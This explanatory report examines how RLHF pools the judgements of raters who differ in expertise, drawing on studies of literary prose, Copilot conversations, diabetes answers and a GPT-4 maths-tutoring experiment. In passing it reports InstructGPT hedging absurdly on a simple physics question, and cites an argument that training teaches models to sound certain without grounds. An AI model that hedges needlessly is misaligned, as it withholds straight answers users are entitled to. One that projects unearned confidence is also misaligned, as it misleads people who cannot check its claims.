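# Training one AI assistant on the average preferences of users who differ in expertise

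## How one assistant is trained on many people's judgements

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model fresh from pretraining tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training, and this stage turns the model into an assistant.

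Post-training has relied heavily on human judgement. Developers pay people to say which of several responses is best, then train the model to give the kind of response those people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people judging differ from one another, and from the assistant's eventual users, in what they know, what they can check and which sources they trust. The argument examined here is that, because of these differences, a single assistant trained towards the average preference may serve none of its users well.

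The example throughout is the request "Can I combine ibuprofen and paracetamol?" (paracetamol is called acetaminophen in the US). It comes from three users: a pharmacist, a worried parent, and a sceptic who distrusts official medicine. All three are asking about an otherwise healthy seventeen-year-old with a fever, so the medical facts are the same. The short answer is yes, within the dose limits on each packet. The pharmacist already knows that and wants the exceptions, such as kidney disease or a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. The parent needs the yes, the doses, and the signs that the teenager should see a doctor. The sceptic needs an explanation to examine, such as that the two drugs act differently and carry different main risks, paracetamol to the liver and ibuprofen to the stomach and kidneys, because "health authorities advise that it is safe" hardly answers the question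 for someone who distrusts them.

Here, a universal assistant is one model with one set of default behaviours that its developer offers to everyone for every purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the general-purpose assistant as a social role, rather like an occupation, and argues that the standards for that role should come from agreement among everyone with a stake in it, not from the preferences of users, developers or humanity at large. In practice, much of the standard has come from raters, people whose judgements of model responses are used in training.

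### From comparisons to behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in unusual detail. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors as raters to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters first wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 other requests, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons of the form "A is better than B".

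Comparisons cover only the responses that somebody has ranked, and a model in training produces new ones all the time. So the team fitted a reward model: a second model that learns from the comparisons to give any response to any request a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. P is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and about 88 per cent when A leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

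The score r depends only on the request and the response, so it has no index for the rater. Suppose that one rater has a pharmacist's training and prefers a technical answer to the medicine question, while another has none and prefers a plain one. The training data then contain two contradictory rows, and neither records who made the choice. The formula can accommodate both only by moving the two scores closer together, just as it would if one person had made both choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) likens this practice to postulating one user whose preferences match the population's average. In this report, pooling means fitting one reward model, or one policy, to all raters' judgements without recording who made them.

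A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a model turns what it receives (the request, the conversation so far, any instructions) into a response. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write it as π(y | x), the probability of giving response y to request x. In the last stage of RLHF, developers adjust the policy so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

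(average score r of the policy's responses) − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

The subtracted term keeps the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and β sets how strongly it does so. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests and no human labels, with the reward model scoring responses in place of human raters.

Ouyang and colleagues' results include a small example of how raters' habits reach every user. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a readiness to admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly, even when users wanted a straight answer. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this was partly because raters, following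 the instruction, favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned that preference and passed it on to the policy.

Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes the method.

### Who the raters were

InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers selected them with a screening test, partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. The researchers then wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters had to guess what the author of a request wanted, and could not see where the response would be used. They were generally told to skip requests that called for expertise they lacked. This rule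 is sensible, but it means that a difficult question about medicines reaches the reward model only through raters who think they are qualified, and may not reach it at all.

Two raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as researchers on an earlier project about summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy for raters whose data had gone into training and 69.6 per cent for the others. One reward model can evidently predict the choices of new raters, at least when they are hired through the same channels and work from similar instructions. The experiment did not test how well it would predict the choices of pharmacists or sceptics.

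We also can't learn from the agreement figure why raters disagreed, because carelessness, taste and real differences in knowledge all lower it in the same way. To save money, the team had a single contractor label most comparisons, so most requests had no second opinion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that labelling examples several times could reveal where raters disagree and "a single model is unlikely to align to all of them", and that in such cases the average preference may be the wrong target. Coyne finds that developers still make strikingly different choices about whom to recruit and how to combine their answers, often with little stated justification, and that they seldom say whether a rater's judgement extends the designers' own view, supplies evidence or carries some authority of its own.

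### What else shapes an assistant

Pooled preferences are only part of what shapes a current assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a wider family of methods that learn from preferences, and that family is only one part of post-training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the standard method and two related ones. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Constitutional AI adds a written list of principles for the model to judge by.

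Developers can also train a model without using preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that in mathematics and programming, they can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution, and reward the model for being right. For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one and then combines into a single score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites developers' recent technical reports as a sign that rubrics and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training, alongside model-generated rewards.

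This considerably weakens the worry about averages for some requests. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who reads it, and an automatic check could confirm that an answer about ibuprofen gives the correct maximum dose. But no answer key can determine whether to open with the dose, the exceptions or an explanation of how the drugs work. A rubric can, but it still gives each response one score for all readers unless somebody includes the user in the criteria. The argument about pooled human preferences therefore applies to only part of modern training, though a related problem can arise in the rest.

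### What an epistemic environment is

The pharmacist, the parent and the sceptic differ in what philosophers call their epistemic environment. The term belongs to social epistemology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as investigating "the epistemic effects of social interactions, practices, norms, and systems", or roughly how other people and institutions help or hinder us in coming to know things. Blake-Turner (2020), in *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment*, defines a community's epistemic environment as all the resources and circumstances that affect whether its members can know, understand or justifiably believe something. These include experts, instruments and what people know about the environment itself. For example, a community without microscopes will struggle to know much about bacteria,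 and someone who knows that lying is common learns less from testimony.

Blake-Turner's definition applies to communities, but an assistant answers one person at a time. One person's epistemic environment is what they know about a subject, what they can check, what they have learned to treat as good evidence, and the sources within reach. The pharmacist has reference works, colleagues and the training to notice a wrong dose. The parent has the leaflet in the packet and a pharmacist to telephone. The sceptic may have the same leaflet but give it little weight. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) remark in *Environmental epistemology* that tools for gaining knowledge that work in one environment may not work in another. An assistant's answer is plausibly such a tool.

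Levy (2022) argues in *Bad Beliefs* that people who reject well-supported claims, about vaccines for instance, are mostly responding rationally to the evidence they have, including evidence about whom to trust. This challenges the view that the sceptic is simply unreasonable. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reasoning is that people have to rely on their community for much of their thinking, and in a polluted information environment this sensible practice leads them to false beliefs. Levy's thesis is contestable, but the case of the sceptic requires only that an appeal to official guidance gives the sceptic weaker grounds for belief than it gives the parent. The facts about the drugs are the same for both.

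People can also disagree because their values differ. Two pharmacists with the same knowledge may disagree about whether to treat a mild fever at all, because one puts comfort first and the other objects to any avoidable risk. Other disagreements are about taste, as when one parent likes a numbered list and another likes a paragraph. If two people would still disagree after learning the same facts and trusting the same sources, the cause is probably values or taste. Real cases mix all of these differences, and a comparison between two responses records only which one the person chose, not why.

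Expertise, meaning a person's knowledge of the subject of a particular request, is part of the environment and changes from request to request. The pharmacist is an expert on ibuprofen but may be a novice when asking about a tax return an hour later, so it helps to sort users separately for each request. A user type is a group of users for whom the same response to the same request has the same value. Shirali and colleagues use a similar notion, giving each type its own reward function, whereas standard training assumes a single reward function for the whole population.

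### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The best response to a request depends on the epistemic environment of the person who makes it.
2. Training pools judgements that raters made in different epistemic environments.
3. The trained policy treats users alike when it cannot tell them apart.
4. It therefore gives such users answers that are best for none of them.

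The steps differ greatly in strength, and the discussion below tests them one at a time. In step 1, the "best" response is the one that most benefits the user's knowledge, decisions or work, which may not be the one the user likes most. The medicine example makes this step plausible, but an invented example cannot show how often such cases arise or how much they matter.

Step 2 is true of pooled training almost by definition, but the InstructGPT record complicates it. Researchers chose raters who agreed with them, and the raters skipped what they did not understand, so they may have differed less from each other than from the eventual users. Much of the trouble would then come from missing the judgements of people unlike the raters, which a better way of combining the raters' judgements would not fix.

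Step 3 follows from what a policy is. If the pharmacist, the parent and the sceptic send identical words with no history or instructions attached, the policy receives the same input and has the same probabilities over responses. Their answers may still differ by chance, but not because of who they are. Shirali and colleagues study a single policy for this reason, since one is unavoidable when the assistant cannot observe user types. The step no longer applies when a user's wording reveals their expertise, as when a pharmacist asks about "concurrent NSAID use" and renal function.

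Step 4 does not follow from the other three steps alone. Training might settle on the answer that is ideal for the parent but worse for the pharmacist and the sceptic. Or one response might suit everybody by giving a plain yes and the doses first, then the mechanism and exceptions. To reach step 4, we must also assume that no such response exists and that training selects a compromise answer, which several types of user find acceptable but which is best for none. Whether training does this depends on what pooling computes. Even a compromise answer may be only slightly worse than each user's best, in which case step 4 would be true but would hardly matter to the seventeen-year-old with the fever.

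## What experts and non-experts prefer

A compromise answer does little harm if people want nearly the same thing, so the argument depends on how much preferences differ with expertise, and above all on whether different groups prefer different answers. If pharmacists prefer one answer about ibuprofen and parents prefer another, any single answer will disappoint somebody. But if both groups prefer the same answer, an assistant that learns to give it serves both reasonably well, even if parents prefer it by a wider margin.

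### Literary writing

Experts and non-experts disagree most clearly about literary prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon hired 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from each author.

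The researchers then made 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage, and asked two groups of readers to pick the better-written passage without knowing which one was AI-written. One group was the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The other was 516 college graduates with no special training in writing, found through a recruitment site. Three writers and 19 graduates judged each pair.

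Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, where a number below 1 means that readers favoured the human passages and a number above 1 the AI passages. On writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. Both ratios look more extreme than the readers' actual choices because the analysis counts every choice twice, once for the winning passage and once for the losing one, which squares the odds. Their square roots give odds of about 0.36 and 1.35, which means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27 per cent of the time and general readers about 57 per cent.

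In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage for its quality in each test, and what the result would have been under two ways of combining the votes.

| Whose choices count | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers | 27% | 58% |
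| General readers | 57% | 70% |
| All choices pooled | 53% | 68% |
| Both groups weighted equally | 42% | 64% |

In the first test, a pooled vote would have favoured the AI because general readers made 2,850 of the 3,300 choices. If the two groups had equal weight, the human writers would win. The result reverses once trained readers cast about a quarter of the votes, so the "average preference" here depends on how many people of each kind the researchers recruited. A reward model that learned from the pooled vote would score the AI passages about 0.13 points higher than the human ones on the Bradley–Terry scale, while one that learned from the trained readers alone would score them about one point lower.

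After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and the gap between them shrank from 30 percentage points to 12. An earlier analysis with fewer general readers had found no significant gap after fine-tuning, but one appeared in the larger sample. Even so, a pooled vote would now pick the kind of passage that both groups favour. The original conflict evidently depended a lot on which passages were compared, and it mostly disappeared when the AI wrote something that both groups liked.

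The general readers also disagreed widely among themselves. In the first test, their Fleiss' kappa for quality was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this, since the researchers required written reasons and excluded people who rushed. The 57 per cent looks more like a slight majority among people with varied tastes than a shared preference for AI prose. The trained readers come closer to being a single type of user.

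Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the reasons judges gave for their choices in what appears to be the same experiment, which had 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. In one pair of passages, GPT-4o wrote that some weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three experts who judged the pair chose the human version, and two of them criticised the simile.

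There is some evidence that the trained readers saw faults that the others missed. In the first test, trained readers were less likely to choose a passage when detection software recognised it as AI writing, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute about 16 per cent of that effect to clichés. General readers showed no such aversion, but they may have noticed the clichés and not minded them. The trained readers came from similar programmes and had written the human passages, so they may also have been rewarding a style that they had all learned. If a general reader would still like a passage after someone pointed out its clichés, the disagreement is about taste.

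Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for a similar split in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and fitted a separate model to each reader's choices to see which features mattered to that reader. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how the themes developed, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

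This helps explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether AI writes better than people. However, each dataset used only one kind of reader. For instance, business students rated short film synopses, while critics and professional writers rated a set that included stories from *The New Yorker*. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed both groups the same pairs, so their evidence is stronger.

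### Information and complex tasks

Experts and non-experts seem to differ less in what they prefer when they want information or help with a task. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's assistant, Bing Copilot, from June 2024. They left out subjects such as travel, where expertise hardly matters. A language model, GPT-4-Turbo, rated both the user and the assistant in each conversation on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It labelled 63.9 per cent of users novices and only 1.6 per cent experts, or about 400 conversations. Each label describes the user's expertise in that conversation only.

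Palta and colleagues found no sign that expert material overwhelmed novices, a possibility they raise. The assistant answered at one of the top two levels of expertise in 77 per cent of conversations, and satisfaction was generally higher in those conversations, whatever the user's level. Satisfaction fell when the answer was below the user's level. On a scale from −100 to 100, it turned negative once the user was one level above the assistant.

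The effect depended heavily on the task. For simple requests, such as recalling or understanding a fact, the gap in expertise between user and assistant had almost no relationship with satisfaction (a correlation of −0.04). For harder requests that involved analysis, evaluation or creating something, larger gaps went with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.29).

This is good news for pooled training. If novices also like expert-level answers, their votes push the assistant in the direction that experts want, even if most raters are novices on most subjects. In the medicine example, the parent may be quite happy with an answer that also covers kidney disease, while the pharmacist would be annoyed by one that repeats the leaflet.

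However, Palta and colleagues also found that users at each level wrote more when the assistant's level was close to their own. They treat word count as a measure of engagement, and suggest that an assistant should balance high expertise with matching the user's level. But the extra words are hard to interpret, because a novice may write more when the conversation is going well or when a novice-level answer left out something important and they had to ask again.

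The satisfaction results need caution too. The researchers used one model both to label expertise and to infer satisfaction from the text of the conversation, without asking the users. If that model tends to rate users as satisfied when an answer is sophisticated, the two measures will rise together even if users are no more satisfied. Human checks of the labels reduce this worry but don't remove it. The data are also correlational, and an answer below the user's level may simply be a bad answer that would disappoint anyone. Finally, a single label for level cannot separate depth from jargon, so the parent's apparent preference for expertise does not show that parents like technical language.

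Health questions provide a more direct test because real people rated the answers. *DiaGuide-LLM* (Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,810 evaluations of answers that GPT-4o and healthcare professionals wrote to questions about diabetes. Participants rated the answers for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy. On all three combined, GPT-4o came out ahead in 46.7 per cent of evaluations and the professionals in 23.3 per cent, though the margins of error are wide (29 to 65 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 to 39 per cent for the professionals).

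People with less education rated GPT-4o higher for helpfulness, empathy and how knowledgeable it seemed, while those with at least four years of higher education rated it higher only for helpfulness and empathy. The better-educated group therefore did not reverse the overall preference, and the differences were small. Education is also a poor measure of expertise as defined here, because someone who left school at sixteen and has managed their own diabetes for twenty years may know far more about it than a lawyer.

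### Different degrees of expertise

Experts may also differ from one another, depending on how well they know the exact subject. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Four "near-experts", all computer scientists, picked existing questions in or near their own fields. Five "deep experts" wrote new questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Both groups ranked reports from different systems, and the researchers compared their rankings with an AI judge's scores.

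The AI judge agreed with the near-experts in 65.0 per cent of comparisons (39 of 60) and with the deep experts in 57.3 per cent (43 of 75). Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge reflects the views of a general researcher better than those of a specialist. If they are right, developers who replace raters with AI feedback would lose the specialist's preferences before pooling any. But samples this small would often differ by as much through chance alone, and the two groups judged different questions, so the conclusion is only a reasonable hypothesis.

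In a larger set of 600 comparisons, each judged by two experts, the experts agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement involved ties, where one expert saw no difference and the other had a preference. Counting ties more leniently raises agreement to about 83 per cent. Still, the experts valued different things. One expert's rankings followed how directly and fully a report answered the question, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported its claims. Experts are therefore not a single user type whose preferences an assistant could learn from any qualified person.

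### What people mean by a truthful answer

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 open answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants described in a few sentences how they would instruct an AI system to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by a friendly and supportive manner, at 23 per cent.

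People meant different things when they asked for the truth. Many just asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who explained further, some wanted claims with reliable sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted the assistant to present every side so that they could decide for themselves. A few asked for unpopular views, or told the assistant to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

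Often one answer can meet all these demands. A reply about the boiling point of water can cite a source and match expert opinion, and no unpopular view is worth mentioning. The demands conflict when experts agree and the user distrusts them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found one such case, in which a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, received factually correct replies and dismissed them as propaganda. In another conversation, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. The comics expert could check the answers independently, while the person asking about vaccines judged them partly by where they seemed to come from, much as the sceptic might judge an answer about ibuprofen.

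These are single cases, and the survey also has limits. Responses averaged 40 words, so people wrote what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention sources may still want them. Two people who sorted the responses into categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), so the percentages are approximate. The survey also measures what people say they want, and they may choose differently when they see two actual answers from an assistant.

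People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no prior hypothesis about this difference and present it as exploratory. Even if it holds up, it is a difference of emphasis, since an answer can easily be both truthful and polite.

Some preferences conflict. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an assistant should seem human, 131 wanted it to and 76 did not. Some asked for warmth and empathy, while others wanted the assistant to keep its distance, and one manner cannot fully satisfy both groups. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, with 106 in favour and 38 against. Both disagreements are mainly about values and taste rather than expertise.

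### The best answer and an acceptable one

People who disagree about which answer is best may still find the same answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Malaysia, where they expected views of a good answer to differ with cultural, religious and regional background. For each of 107 requests, three participants from a pool of 20 judged whether each of three AI answers was acceptable. For 79 per cent of requests, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

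The usual method of training on comparisons hides cases where several answers are acceptable, because a rater who must rank answers can't report that two of them are fine. When Chua and colleagues counted only the most widely accepted answer to each request, the first of the three answers won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14. When they counted every answer that had majority approval, the totals were 79, 80 and 73. The third answer did poorly in the first count even though most people accepted it almost as often as the others.

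Chua and colleagues see this as a failure of training methods that select a single answer, because these methods discard other valid ones. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either date can be right depending on the history a person has in mind. An answer that explained both dates would probably satisfy everyone.

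The 79 per cent figure mostly reflects how easily people accept answers, and does not show that different communities supported different ones. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they rated. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80 per cent of requests would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. Approval by two people out of three can also leave the third with an answer they reject. The participants differed in background, but not necessarily in expertise.

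Despite these limits, the study suggests that a universal assistant is less likely to be useless to many people. If people commonly find several answers acceptable, there will often be a compromise answer that few users complain about. This doesn't show that anyone is getting the best answer available, and a developer who sees only that users accept the answers would have little reason to look for better ones.

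### Which requests divide people

People seem to have opposed preferences when they judge an answer by different standards. Trained readers and general readers apply different standards to prose, and people who trust experts and people who distrust them apply different standards to evidence. Improving an answer by one standard may not improve it by the other, and may make it worse.

Preferences seem to converge when a better answer for the expert is also a better answer for the novice. This is probably true of many factual questions and complex tasks, because everyone gains from correct and thorough work, even though only some users notice when it is missing. This explanation fits the Copilot and diabetes results, but neither study tested it. Testing the case of the pharmacist and the parent would require specialists and laypeople to choose between the same answers to the same factual questions,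 which neither study had them do. On present evidence, the pharmacist and the parent could probably share a favourite answer if it was thorough and easy to follow. The sceptic is more likely to prefer a different one, more because of distrust of the sources than lack of knowledge. These conclusions are about what people like, which may not be what helps them.

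## Liking an answer and being helped by it

A person can like an answer that doesn't help them, so a developer who trains an assistant on people's choices has to decide what to treat those choices as evidence of. Coyne describes three possibilities, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether to pool experts' choices with novices'.

### What a rater's choice is for

Raters may stand in for designers who have no time to judge every response themselves, a role Coyne calls extension. The developer should hire people who judge as the designers would and drop those who diverge too far. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the raters' choices, because any disagreement is noise around the designers' view. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

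A rater's choice may instead be evidence about something else, and the developer should choose raters according to what that is. To find out whether a dose is correct, the developer needs people who know about medicines and can leave out everyone else. A majority vote among them still makes sense because there is one right answer. Finding out what the public considers offensive requires a representative sample, and the developer should record the percentage on each side as well as the majority view, because the aim is to measure how opinion is divided.

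Finally, raters may have authority, meaning a right to settle the matter whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this right, but thinks a random and representative group could, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer agrees to give it that role. How to count the votes is then a question of fairness. Coyne mentions starting with majority rule and possibly giving some groups extra weight, but does not settle on a rule.

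Pooling experts' choices with novices' is a mistake if the choices are evidence about a medical fact. Suppose three pharmacists vote on whether an answer gives the right maximum dose, and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time. Their majority verdict will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If six people who can only guess join them with equal votes, the figure falls to about 82 per cent.

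If the raters have authority, leaving those six people out would be a mistake. Coyne gives the example of whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne thinks deciding whether to take a stance on it needs democratic input, and a panel of political scientists would not represent the public. Novices have to make up roughly the same share of the raters as they do of the public.

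In many rating tasks, people have to guess which of these jobs they are doing. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this to refer to company policy, the community's standards or their own. Some of the disagreement between raters may come from this confusion. A parent who picks the friendlier of two answers about ibuprofen may be choosing the tone they like, while the developer treats the choice as evidence that the answer is better.

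### Separate ratings for separate qualities

Coyne proposes that developers replace the single overall rating with ratings of separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining the results. For the medicine question, pharmacists could check the dose, and parents could report whether they understood the answer. The designers could decide how formal the answer should be, since Coyne thinks a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. This would cost more than a single rating, but Coyne cites earlier work in which ratings of separate aspects gave better results than overall ones.

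One objection is that training still has to trade the dimensions off against each other, so somebody must decide how to weigh accuracy against clarity. Coyne concedes that the proposal leaves this open. He replies that any single score already contains a hidden weighting, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting should come from the designers, from evidence or from a representative group.

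That reply is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem when users differ in expertise. The pharmacist would give up a lot of plain language for one more exception, and the parent would not. If the developer sets one weighting for everybody, they are still averaging users' preferences, just at a later stage. Separate ratings do at least make the trade-off visible and keep a judgment about tone from counting as a judgment about the dose.

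### How beliefs enter a preference

Even a rater with the right aims may choose the wrong answer because of a false belief. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. It studies agents that act in an environment, such as simulated cars, where raters compare two short stretches of behaviour. Standard methods assume that raters judge only what they see, or that they expect the agent to behave perfectly afterwards. The paper proposes instead that raters judge each stretch by what they believe the agent can do. Its formula keeps the Bradley–Terry form, but each score measures how good the actions are if the agent goes on to behave as the rater expects.

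Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who wants a quick and safe arrival and thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car actually drives badly, training on that preference could send it off the cliff. A rater with the same goal but a more accurate view of the car's driving would choose the inland road.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent's total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, an error of one point could reduce total reward by up to 100 points, so the limit is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the rater's belief becomes accurate.

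They then tested whether beliefs change people's choices. Participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. All of them then compared the same kinds of driving clips, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

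These beliefs were about the car's abilities rather than the subject of an answer, so applying the result to chatbots is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Two parents may both want the teenager to recover safely, but if one wrongly believes that ibuprofen and paracetamol react dangerously together, that parent will prefer an answer that forbids the combination. The training data will show two people with different preferences, although they want the same thing and one has a fact wrong.

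### What a person can check

The damage from such mistakes depends on how much of an answer's quality the reader can assess. In a simple model, the benefit of an answer is v + h, where v is the part any reader can see, such as clarity, and h is the part that takes knowledge to see, such as whether the dose is right. A reader's liking for the answer is v + c × h, where c runs from 0, for someone who can check none of h, to 1, for someone who can check all of it.

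Suppose one answer is clearer and scores one point higher on v, while another is more accurate and scores two points higher on h. The more accurate answer is more beneficial by one point, but any reader with c below 0.5, such as a parent with c = 0.2, will prefer the clearer one. A pharmacist with c = 0.9 will prefer the more accurate one. If parents outnumber pharmacists among the raters, the worse answer wins the pooled vote. When two answers differ only in v, however, the parent's choice is as good a guide as the pharmacist's.

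Asking a real expert doesn't entirely solve the parent's problem, because the parent also has to judge who is an expert. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, by Martire, Neal and colleagues, reviews research on how laypeople judge expertise, for example in courtrooms. Laypeople lack the knowledge to analyse what an expert did, and experts often struggle to explain their methods clearly. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, with even fewer outward signs of competence to judge by.

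Readers who cannot check an answer may judge it by its confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters reward fluent, certain answers and penalise admissions of ignorance, so training teaches models to sound sure whether or not they have grounds. DeVilling cites a comparison of chatbots with doctors in which evaluators preferred the chatbots' answers for quality and empathy, but the researchers did not separately assess accuracy. The claim is plausible but too general. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to reward humility, and the model sometimes hedged too much, so raters' instructions evidently matter as well as their instincts.

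### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

A direct test of the gap between liking an answer and benefiting from it has to measure both. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) came close, using GPT-4 in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without any help.

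The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives average marks for the students without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot, which together produce these figures:

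| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same on the exam.

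Students who had used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less and done worse in the exam than students without AI. Those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. When Bastani and colleagues asked how much exam time students would give up in return for AI help, GPT Base users offered over two minutes more than students who had not used AI, and GPT Tutor users offered nearly four minutes more. A developer who looked only at these answers would conclude that both chatbots were helping.

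Still, the students valued GPT Tutor more than GPT Base, and it was the better of the two. No student tried both, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests that novices may rank two kinds of help correctly while overestimating how much either helps them.

The harm seems to have come from students copying answers. The most common opening message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and when the researchers sent that message, the model solved the problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors lowered practice marks, as expected if students were copying. But its errors of method did not detectably lower marks on the matching exam questions, so the students had probably not absorbed the model's reasoning, faulty or otherwise. Secondary students can usually check arithmetic, yet arithmetic mistakes lowered their practice marks about as much as mistakes in method did,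 so being able to check an answer protects people only if they actually check it.

Students with lower previous grades gained more from GPT Base during practice, but the harm to exam results did not differ significantly by previous grades. General grades are a rough measure of what students already knew, since a good student can be a novice at a particular topic. GPT Tutor also had both better information and different instructions than GPT Base, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference in results.

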